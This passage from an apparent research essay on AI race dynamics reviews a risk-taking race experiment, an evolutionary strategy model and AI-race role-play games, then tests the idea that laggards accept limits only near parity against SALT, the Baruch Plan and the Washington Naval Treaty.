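Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The evidence that a lead affects these players differently from those who had just chosen Safe (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the headline result. In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all players, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but not significantly.

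### Why the winners took more risks

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did because the rules make this inevitable, so the finding only seems to contradict the title. Each player moves one step per round, plus half a step for each Unsafe move, so the player with more Unsafe moves always wins. In a nine-round race, five Unsafe moves give a total of 11.5 steps and four give 11. Unlike A in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, no player can be ahead because they are more capable.

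Habitual risk-takers will therefore tend to be in front and to choose Unsafe next time, which could hide a real tendency for leaders to choose Unsafe less often. That may be why the estimate becomes more negative when the regression includes the first move, which is a rough sign of a player's habits.

The bias could also run in the other direction. In every round, players saw their risk of a setback on the screen, and this risk depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. A player who wanted to keep the risk low might switch to Safe after getting ahead, without thinking about the rival.

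The payoffs also encouraged laggards to take risks. A player who is certain to lose a nine-round race earns an extra 1.4 points from each Unsafe move and risks nothing, because losers can't suffer a setback. A player who is certain to win earns the same 1.4 points, but in the 60% group each Unsafe move also adds almost 7 percentage points to the risk of losing about 110 points, an expected loss of about 7 points. People who cared only about money would therefore take more risks when they were well behind, even if they had no particular fear of losing.

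The experiment therefore gives some support to the models in which laggards gamble, but only in a game that let losers gamble for free.

### A model with four strategies

The experiment builds on a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Simulated players race against each other and tend to copy whoever earns more. When the final prize is large and close, players do better if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe, provided the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe players relative to safe ones. But these players settle on safe behaviour only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s).

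At the experiment's speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but the race pushes them to be unsafe. The 60% group falls in this range and the 90% group is above it, so the theory would suggest a clear difference between the groups, but the experiment didn't show one. The comparison is only rough, because the formulas assume a larger final prize relative to the payments in each round.

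After seeing the data, Fernández Domingos and Han built a new version with four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

If the simulated players copy successful strategies fairly reliably, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%.

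Always Safe does badly because it is easy to exploit. A rival can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single Unsafe move carries a 10% risk of a setback. The rival can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from a tie between two safe players.

When the risk of a setback is 90%, Conditionally Safe succeeds for a less encouraging reason. Against an Unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. It therefore finishes second and avoids any chance of a setback, which is better than winning at that level of risk. Finishing second would not protect a laggard in an AI race if the winner's system caused a disaster for everyone.

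In the version that fits the data best, players respond less to differences in earnings and switch strategies at random more often. It reproduces the main pattern of more Unsafe play at 10% than at 60% or 90%. This isn't a demanding test, because there are only three groups to match and Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies after seeing how people had played.

None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han treat the two conditional ones as rough substitutes for a rule based on distance, but both only copy the rival's last move. The model's fit is therefore stronger evidence that people copy their rivals than that falling behind makes them reckless.

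### Earlier contests

Economists studied risk-taking in contests long before anyone set one up as an AI race. Citing *Risk-taking tournaments* by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) and other work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. A laggard in an AI race could easily be in both situations.

But the effect varies with the rules of the contest and with people's relative standing and earlier results. For this they cite Genakos and Pagliero (2012), who studied how weightlifters' rank partway through a competition relates to the risks they take. A weightlifter who attempts too much weight mainly harms their own result, so this kind of evidence has the same limitation as the online experiment.

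Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), an experiment with repeated patent races, is closer to a technology race. But according to Fernández Domingos and Han, few experiments have studied repeated races in which a risky shortcut speeds up progress and also builds up danger.

### Role-playing an AI race

Role-play is less controlled than these experiments, but players can negotiate, spy on each other and sign agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports observations from 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players typically form four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. The teams choose policies and decide how much research to put into capability and safety, and they can keep their choices secret. The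 most advanced AI in the game transforms society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually helps determine whether that AI is safe.

Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, from places such as AI companies, think tanks and universities. Five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

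Even with these players, no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies often told governments how important safety was while putting most of their own research into capability. As they neared the finish, they hurried to do the missing safety work. In some games, players did pause before reaching the most advanced level, and those games often turned out better. Real leaders may also find it easier to stop while the most advanced AI is still some way off.

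The teams in second place were dangerous too. In what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "quite a few games", the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attackers were usually a government and a company from the same country, and they might use a cyber operation or military force. Sometimes they attacked even a leader that had been very careful about safety, because they feared living under a rival's values.

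Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that an agreement protecting each side's autonomy was critical, but they could not say how to stop the winner from breaking it, which is the commitment problem again. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources chose to cheat.

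Leads in the game were also easy to lose. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it could erase a team's lead so that several teams finished together.

### Why the role-plays are weaker evidence

These findings depend on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper with one other person. They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They give few exact counts and don't say how far ahead teams were when refusing to delay. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so many of these refusals may have come in close races, and a team with a long, secure lead might have waited.

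The game encourages some of this behaviour. It is designed so that companies race ahead unless governments intervene early, and players do not have to live with a broken promise or an unsafe system after the final turn. But many players knew a lot about AI risk and might have been expected to be unusually cautious, which makes the complete absence of delays harder to dismiss.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports on an earlier version of the game, played at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In the unstructured games, the results of players' actions depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works. The organisers also suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. This helps people discover possibilities they might overlook, but it makes the games a poor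 guide to how often anything would happen.

Avin and colleagues cite research in which groups who acted out real conflicts predicted the real parties' decisions much better than people who only imagined being in their position. Role-play can therefore be informative, but these games cannot yet be checked against a completed AI race.

### From players to laboratories and states

The largest difference between the online experiment and an AI race is that a setback in the experiment left the rival unharmed. If a disaster would harm everyone, a laggard would have something to lose by gambling, which might make it more careful. But each side would bear only part of the harm it caused, which might make it less careful. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

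Han and colleagues report that the results of their model stay the same when the racers share the setback. But the model's players are simulated and copy success, and people might behave differently if their choices could cost someone else money. The model also leaves out people who aren't in the race, who would suffer much of the harm from an AI disaster.

Losers in the experiment also earned far less than winners. In a typical race, a winner who avoided a setback might earn about 110 points and a careful loser about 9. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is an enmity of about 0.9, so the experiment is closest to a race between very hostile rivals. Two companies that could both make good profits might behave quite differently.

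Players also saw every move their rival made. If people copy what they see, a visibly careful developer might encourage its competitors to be careful too. But real developers can hide much of their safety work, or the lack of it, so a competitor may respond to rumours or its own fears instead. Real developers also make decisions over months, with many people involved, while players had two minutes for each move.

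Because the players could not make agreements, the experiment can't show whether laggards would refuse a freeze. Players in the role-plays could make agreements, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare a freeze with an equal ceiling or a catch-up guarantee. Someone could make this comparison quite cheaply by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start, large in some pairs and small in others, and then offering both players different kinds of limit. Choosing the leader at random would also separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of the habits that put a player there.

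## Nuclear arms talks: the Soviet Union and parity in SALT

In January 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union was far behind and refused. In May 1972, the two countries signed a freeze, and by then the Soviet Union had more missile launchers than the United States. The case is a good test of the claim that laggards accept limits only when they are nearly level, because the Soviet Union, unlike the players in the online experiment, had real offers of restraint to accept or refuse.

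A launcher is a silo, pad or submarine tube for a missile. American officials chose to limit launchers rather than missiles because launchers are easier to verify. The land-based missiles in the table are intercontinental, which means they can reach either country from the other.

| Year | US land-based launchers | Soviet land-based launchers | US submarine launchers | Soviet submarine launchers |
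|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | about 830 | 205–235 | about 420 | 72 |
| 1965 | about 850 | 250–350 | about 500 | 75 |
| 1966 | about 900 | about 340 | about 590 | 78 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | over 700 | 656 | 87 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | about 900 | 656 | 138 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,046–1,056 | 656 | 215 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | about 1,300 | 656 | 311 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | about 1,500 | 656 | about 400 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,527 | 656 | 516 |

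The Soviet figures are mostly US intelligence estimates, such as those for 1964 and 1965 published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The submarine missile figures up to 1970 are based on warhead counts in Norris and Cochran's *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997), which equal the missile counts because each Soviet submarine missile then carried one warhead. The figures are for different times of year, and the rounded ones are approximate.

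The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 and improved its missiles instead. According to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), the Soviet Union moved ahead in land-based launchers in 1970 and in submarine launchers in 1974–75.

### A freeze proposed by the leader

In a message on 21 January 1964, President Johnson suggested exploring a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of offensive and defensive strategic nuclear weapons. That month, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said the United States was building a force superior enough to destroy the Soviet Union, its satellites and China as societies, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. A freeze would have left the Soviet Union with about one land-based launcher for every four American ones.

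The Soviet objections appear in an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which helped design the freeze. Soviet diplomats complained that the freeze left out shorter-range missiles and still allowed the multilateral force, a planned NATO force with nuclear missiles. When the Americans presented their inspection demands in August, the Soviet side called them excessive. One Soviet ambassador hinted in private that something might be possible without inspections, but he made no counterproposal.

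Britain would also have been free to arm. According to Hansard (1964), the British parliamentary record, the prime minister said in March that the United States had promised to keep supplying Polaris submarine missiles whatever happened to the freeze. In July, a British minister told the House of Commons that there had been no progress because the Russians still would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964).

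The agency concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. Soviet leaders had already rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the United States proposed when it alone had the bomb. That conclusion is an American interpretation, and the Soviet objections in 1964 were mostly about other things, but the two sides' reactions to another proposal that year fit it quite well. The United States proposed that both countries stop producing material for nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union replied that this might reveal the size of its stockpile, which was much smaller than the American one. The United States, which was ahead, also judged the halt by its effect on the gap. Its Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might then no longer favour the United States.

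The Soviet Union did accept some limits while it was behind. In 1963, it signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In April 1964, it joined the United States and Britain in announcing cuts in the production of nuclear material. Nobody inspected the cuts, and the agency doubted that the Soviet Union had made all of them. Neither step stopped it from building more missiles, so the claim can apply only to limits that would keep a laggard behind.

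Johnson renewed the offer in 1966, adding that progress on a freeze could lead to significant reductions (American Presidency Project, *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on Its Reconvening in Geneva*).

### From refusal to talks

In January 1967, as missile defences were becoming a concern, Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks. Kosygin agreed in principle. But the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained in a statement to the American ambassador that the United States was using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. Gromyko wanted both sides to cut their offensive weapons to strictly limited numbers, which would make them equally secure. This was in effect a request for a low equal ceiling, which would have required the United States to give up far more weapons than the Soviet Union. His complaint is better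 evidence for the claim than anything the Soviet diplomats said in 1964.

Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US disarmament agency, told senior colleagues in March that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with an advantage in shorter-range missiles and missile defences. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted to maintain American superiority. In its message to Moscow, the United States nevertheless said that limits should not "freeze an advantage to one or the other side", and proposed that each country rely on its own intelligence for verification. The Soviet government did not reply.

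Johnson and Kosygin met in June 1967 at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued there that missile defences would speed up the arms race because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Kosygin was not prepared to discuss this and said he would have to consult Moscow. He insisted that talks cover offensive and defensive weapons together, and he was shocked when McNamara said that offensive weapons were more cost-effective. A few months earlier, he had told reporters in London that defensive systems prevented deaths and did not cause the arms race. The disagreement over which weapons were dangerous therefore contributed a lot to the failure at Glassboro, as did the question of who was ahead.

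In September, American officials drafted an offer that came much closer to equality. If the Soviet Union cut its combined total of shorter-range and submarine launchers to 656, the United States would reduce its 1,054 land-based launchers to match the Soviet number of land-based launchers. The government took no formal action on the draft, so it is unknown whether a laggard with two thirds of the leader's land-based launchers would have accepted parity.

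By the spring of 1968, Charles Bohlen, a senior American diplomat, wanted to propose a ban on new land-based launchers. William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected that the Soviet Union would see this as heavily favouring the United States. President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, without a specific proposal, as Foster preferred, and on 1 July he announced that the two governments had agreed to hold talks. An American news commentary from that day, published as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), attributed the Soviet agreement to Soviet leaders' belief that they now had parity. The Soviet Union had about 900 land-based launchers, according to an estimate quoted in the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), but only about a fifth as many submarine launchers as the United States.

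The Soviet government proposed to begin talks on 30 September 1968, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August and the United States let the date pass. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not open until November 1969, under President Nixon. Soviet leaders had agreed to talk in mid-1968, so a test of the claim should use the balance of forces at that time, not the more even balance of November 1969.

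According to *NSSM-28 Report* (Smith, 1969), a study for the White House, the United States and the Soviet Union had almost exactly the same number of land-based launchers in mid-1969, but the United States had 581 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 140–150, and 4,206 warheads to 1,505. The study also estimated that a nuclear war in 1970 would kill at least 100 million people in each country, whichever struck first. If parity means that neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, the two countries had reached it well before their forces were equal in size.

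### What the 1972 freeze limited

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), signed in Moscow on 26 May, was to last five years. It banned both countries from starting to build additional land-based launchers after 1 July 1972 but allowed them to finish those already under construction and to replace old missiles with better ones. A protocol to the agreement gives the totals for submarines, but the text gives none for land-based launchers. The figure of 1,618 land-based launchers for the Soviet Union matches the count in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972), which found 1,527 in operation and 91 under construction.

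| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| All launchers before replacements | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each country had to give up older launchers to reach its higher submarine limit. The United States would have had to give up 54 older land-based launchers to go from 656 to 710, as the Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains. It never made that exchange. The Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950 only by dismantling older launchers on land or at sea.

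The agreement left the United States with about 650 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, but it didn't limit the weapons in which the United States led. According to NATO (1973), it placed no limit on long-range bombers or cruise missiles. It also didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States began deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target in 1970, and the Soviet Union didn't do so until 1974–75. A submarine with 16 of the new Poseidon missiles could carry up to 160 such warheads but still counted as 16 launchers.

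According to the US Defense Department, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in mid-1972 and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By mid-1976 the totals were about 8,900 and 3,500, so the American lead grew from 3,200 warheads to 5,400 during a freeze. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, growth in computing power weakens the agreement over time. Growth in warheads weakened the SALT freeze in the same way, although it at first favoured the United States.

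The two governments had discussed limiting multiple warheads in 1970. The United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with inspections. This would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing a technology that the United States had already tested. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that would have left it free to test them. Each proposal favored the side that made it, and the two governments did not agree on a limit.

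Americans disagreed about the unequal launcher limits. Supporters argued that the limits should be compared with the forces the Soviet Union would have had after five years without an agreement, according to an account from the period republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). An earlier forecast in the CIA's *Strategic Offense* gives this argument some support. It projected about 2,500 Soviet land-based launchers in 1974 if the rate of deployment continued. But construction had slowed by 1972. Smith's study estimated that 228–290 Soviet land-based launchers were under construction in 1969, compared with the 91 that the CIA counted just before the signing. The freeze on land-based launchers came when the Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States and seemed to be finishing its expansion.

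### What each side meant by equality

In September 1968, Johnson's government suggested general principles for the talks. In their reply, the Soviets added that limits should give neither side a military advantage and should assure "equal security" for both. Soviet negotiators later used the phrase "equality and equal security", which didn't necessarily mean equal numbers of the same weapons.

| Standard | Who used it | What it compared |
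|---|---|---|
| Equality and equal security | Soviet negotiators | The threats each country faced, including US aircraft based in Europe and the submarines of US allies |
| Equal levels | Senator Henry Jackson and the US Congress | Intercontinental forces, with the same limits for both countries |
| Essential equivalence | US defense officials in the 1970s | Overall capability, so that an advantage in one kind of weapon could offset a disadvantage in another |

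The Soviet Union considered a weapon strategic if it could hit the Soviet Union or the United States from where it was based. American aircraft in Europe and on nearby carriers could reach Soviet territory, but Soviet medium-range missiles could reach only America's allies. Soviet negotiators therefore wanted to count those aircraft but not the missiles. American officials replied that the aircraft were there to defend those allies, and they wanted to count only weapons with intercontinental range.

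Smith's study excluded 673 shorter-range Soviet missile launchers and hundreds of medium bombers from its main comparison, along with American carrier aircraft and fighter-bombers in Europe. According to the study, counting these weapons would significantly improve the Soviet position, but the United States would still have more warheads that could reach the other country.

The Soviet statement of 17 May 1972 shows how the formula worked for submarines. It credited the United States and its NATO allies with up to 50 submarines and 800 launchers, of which 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American. The Soviet maximum of 950 launchers was 19% above that allied total and 34% above the American maximum of 710. The Soviet side argued that the higher limit only partly made up for its disadvantages, since American submarines could use bases outside the United States. It also claimed the right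 to build more submarines if America's allies did. The American delegation rejected the whole argument twice before the signing.

"Essential equivalence" was a more flexible idea. An American official could use it to defend the 1972 agreement, in which more American warheads and bombers made up for fewer launchers. But it gave no rule for how many warheads a launcher was worth. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* similarly describes overall strategic equivalence as hard to define because the two countries had different forces and different commitments to allies. Essential equivalence also covered appearances, because officials worried that other countries would treat the United States as weaker if its numbers were visibly lower.

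### The leader in warheads asks for equal launchers

When the Soviet Union proposed "equal security" in 1968, the US Defense Department wanted to remove the word "equal" because it might imply equal numbers of some weapons. The rest of the government kept a version of it, partly because the United States had accepted the principle of equality in 1961.

Four years later, the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers, and Congress itself called for equality. Senator Jackson, a Democrat who thought the Interim Agreement gave away too much, attached an amendment to the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1972). In it, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Comparing only intercontinental forces excluded the American aircraft in Europe that Soviet negotiators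 wanted to count.

President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missile launchers with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for compensation for American forces in Europe and for allied submarines. In return, it kept its very large missiles, which the United States had wanted to cut.

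The ceiling on multiple warheads is a clear example of terms that let a laggard catch up. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the United States was to put multiple warheads on 550 land-based missiles and on the missiles of 31 Poseidon submarines, for a total of 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union was only beginning to deploy missiles with multiple warheads. A freeze in 1974 would have preserved a huge American lead, but the equal ceiling left both countries room to expand, and the Soviet Union had much more to gain.

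The two governments then spent almost five years turning the accord into a treaty. SALT II, signed in June 1979, kept the limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers but required it to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 and the United States about 2,280, so to meet the lower limit the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250 and the United States about 30. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted larger cuts than its rival in a category where it now led, although the US Senate never approved the treaty.

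Multiple warheads remained a problem. The United States had kept its advantage in them out of the 1972 agreement, so the Soviet Union was also free to deploy them, and later did so on larger missiles that could carry more. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes a substantial increase in Soviet land-based warheads to this deployment and describes the SALT II limits on multiple warheads as moderate.

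### Other reasons for the Soviet change

The Soviet Union became more willing to accept limits as it caught up, but several other things, including the cost of its forces, changed at about the same time. Cost may explain why Soviet leaders eventually wanted to stop adding launchers, but not why they waited until they had caught up. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* described a decade of vigorous and costly expansion, and an agreement could have limited further spending. But a freeze in 1964 would have saved much more, and the Soviet Union still built new submarines and a new generation of missiles after 1972.

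Missile defence fits the timing better. In September 1967, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited system, and Soviet diplomats began to show more interest in talks the following spring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that announcing such a system would pressure the Soviet Union to agree to a freeze on defences. However, the Soviet ambassador had expressed interest in limits in December 1966, before the American decision.

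The desire to limit defences also supports part of the parity explanation. An effective American missile defence, particularly when combined with multiple warheads, could have opened a new gap just as the Soviet Union was closing the old one. *Preponderance Lost* says that the United States planned its new missiles to overwhelm any Soviet defences. The missile defence treaty that accompanied the Interim Agreement set the same limits for both sides and so protected the Soviet Union from a contest it might well have lost.

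China gave Soviet leaders another reason to improve relations with the United States. The CIA's 1976 report lists China among the threats that shaped Soviet ideas about deterrence, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. But Soviet leaders had already agreed to arms talks in July 1968, so the border fighting can't explain that decision. Rivalry with China could still have made them more eager for an agreement by 1972.

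The change in American inspection demands is harder to dismiss. In 1964, the United States insisted on inspections, whereas the Interim Agreement relied on each country's own means of observation, mainly satellites. The Soviet Union therefore accepted a different offer from the one it had refused. It might have accepted a freeze without inspections in 1964, as its ambassador hinted.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the United States offered in March 1967 to rely on its own intelligence rather than inspections, yet the Soviet Union did not commit itself to talks until the following year. The delay had other possible causes, including the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East. Smith's study could not fully explain it but noted considerable opposition within the Soviet government, apparently centred on the military. Dropping inspections was probably necessary for an agreement,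 but it was not enough to produce one quickly while the United States was clearly ahead.

Parity therefore remains the best single explanation of the timing, and the main evidence for it is Gromyko's complaint about preserving the existing situation. But the evidence doesn't show how close to parity a laggard must be before it will accept limits. When the Soviet Union agreed to talk in 1968, it had about 60% as many missile launchers as the United States and roughly a quarter as many warheads. It was also building launchers quickly while the United States was not, so its leaders could expect to be level or ahead by the time they signed an agreement.

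In 1972, the United States accepted having fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union accepted having fewer warheads. The claim that laggards accept limits only near equality is too simple here, because each side lagged on one measure. But the Soviet Union did not accept any limit that would have kept it behind on warheads. When it agreed at Vladivostok to limit missiles with multiple warheads, the ceiling was high enough for it to catch up.

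## Other treaties between unequal parties

The Soviet Union had turned down a much larger American offer before it refused the freeze of 1964. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and license the rest. The Baruch Plan would have led to an equal ceiling of zero bombs for every country. The two countries mainly disagreed about which of them should give something up first.

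### The Baruch Plan

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its weapons last. In his speech, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said it would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how once a system of control was in effective operation. One of the authority's earliest tasks, however, would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, the raw materials of nuclear energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this order of steps as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have learned Soviet secrets before giving up much itself, and could then have abandoned the plan having lost little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans did not know about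 its research and uranium, and that it would have to reveal both immediately under the plan.

The plan did contain something like a catch-up guarantee. The authority would have spread its plants around the world so that, according to the American report on which Baruch based his plan, countries would be left with a balance of facilities if the system collapsed. This reassured a laggard but was bound to worry the leader. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of these plants might have a bomb within 12 months, whereas starting from nothing could take several years.

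Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Soviet Union would keep its Security Council veto, which Baruch wanted to remove for atomic matters. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over the veto mattered little, because the only real penalty for a serious violation was the threat of war, which a veto could not prevent.

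In October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for maintaining the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

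Molotov's complaint is what the claim about laggards would predict, but Stalin might have refused any terms. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin did approve a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised the lack of it, but according to the Wilson Center's account, it is doubtful that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. If he would have refused any terms, his refusal of these is little evidence of what a more willing laggard would accept.

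The United States wasn't very willing either. Many American officials believed they would keep their monopoly for years and stay ahead in any race that followed, so saw little reason to make concessions. This resembles Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is too far ahead won't share its technology, but these officials overestimated their lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several separate reasons, and that better policymaking alone would probably not have saved it.

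### Japan accepts 60%

Japan accepted a permanently lower limit than its rivals in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed that countries build no capital ships (battleships and other warships of over 10,000 tons) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The reference publisher EBSCO gives the final ceilings as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan.

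Japan wanted 70%, or 367,500 tons, rather than the 60% the Americans insisted on. The difference was only one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed, but both navies thought it might decide a war. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021), the Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of its opponent's strength to win in the western Pacific, close to home. The US Navy's calculations were much the same, which is why the Americans held to 60%. No ratio could make both sides safe, so an agreement had to change something besides the ratio.

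Minutes of a meeting in December 1921, quoted by Pell in *Memorandum of Conversation*, record that the chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, still thought Japan was entitled to 70% and asked how he could justify 60% to his own people. He suggested it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave several of its own islands unfortified. Hughes first suggested letting either country fortify its islands if it gave notice, after which the other could leave the naval agreement. He later said he might accept Kato's idea as part of a wider settlement.

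The final treaty froze fortifications in much of the Pacific but exempted Hawaii. Without a strong base further west, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of kilometres from its supplies, so the 60% ratio left Japan in a stronger position than it would have otherwise. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. Kato had clearly been bargaining over the bases, although *The Naval Ratio*, a December 1921 newspaper report on Papers Past, described Japan's acceptance of the ratio as unconditional.

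Japan may have gained more from the concession than the United States lost. When American officials discussed the clause in 1936, an admiral pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general called the islands indefensible. But Norman Davis, an American negotiator, thought the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific in return for a promise of political stability that Japan had not kept.

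Kato also accepted 60% because Japan would probably have done worse without a treaty. Japan's delegates claimed that their fleet was already at 70.5% of the American one, but that figure left out the many ships that the United States was still building. According to Time's *International Words of Warning* (1934), the ships that the United States had built or begun would soon have made it the greatest naval power in history, and Japan was glad to sign. Kato told his protesting officers that Japan needed the treaty for its finances and its relations with the United States. As both an admiral and the navy minister, he was well placed to overrule them.

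Britain too accepted less than its lead in existing ships, which was 147 to the American 100 by the Japanese count. It expected to come third if the race continued, so it preferred guaranteed equality with the United States. The treaty also set no overall limit on cruisers, so Britain could keep building the ones it needed to protect its long sea routes.

### Why Japan gave notice

Kato died in 1923. The treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy began to challenge it openly in 1930, when another conference extended limits to smaller ships. On 29 December 1934, Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, gave notice that his government would end the treaty. It expired two years later.

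The Japanese Foreign Office gave two main reasons for denouncing the treaty, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. It said that ships, aircraft and other weapons had developed so much that the old ratio no longer protected Japan, and that an inferior ratio damaged national prestige and would cause permanent discontent. Japan asked instead for a "common upper limit", set as low as possible. Saito said Japan was willing to discard half its navy to get one. If he meant half the tonnage the treaty allowed Japan, the common limit would have been 157,500 tons, and the United States and Britain would each have had to give up 70% of their allowed tonnage. Gromyko's request in 1967 for low, equal limits on offensive weapons would have had a similar effect.

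The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied that his country stood for equality of security rather than equality of armaments. This principle suited the United States, which had more ships. In the SALT talks, Soviet negotiators used nearly the same words to argue for higher limits for their own side, so a country's use of the phrase is little evidence of whether it is ahead or behind.

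The stated reasons may not have been the real ones. The Foreign Office was addressing foreign governments as well as an angry public, and the same newspaper article mentions rumours of a plot against a Japanese leader over the delay in ending the treaty. Japan had also occupied Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, so it had less to lose by annoying the other powers. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* reported that Japan had asked the other countries to join it in ending the treaty, and that none had agreed.

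In January 1936, Japan withdrew from new talks in London after the other powers refused a common limit. A Japanese spokesman quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Policy* said that Japan did not intend to build up to the British and American level. The following year, Japan began building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, though the treaty had allowed no more than 35,000. In 1940, Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy. Kato had signed the treaty to avoid this kind of race, but Japan's later leaders chose to risk it.

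### Testing first, signing later

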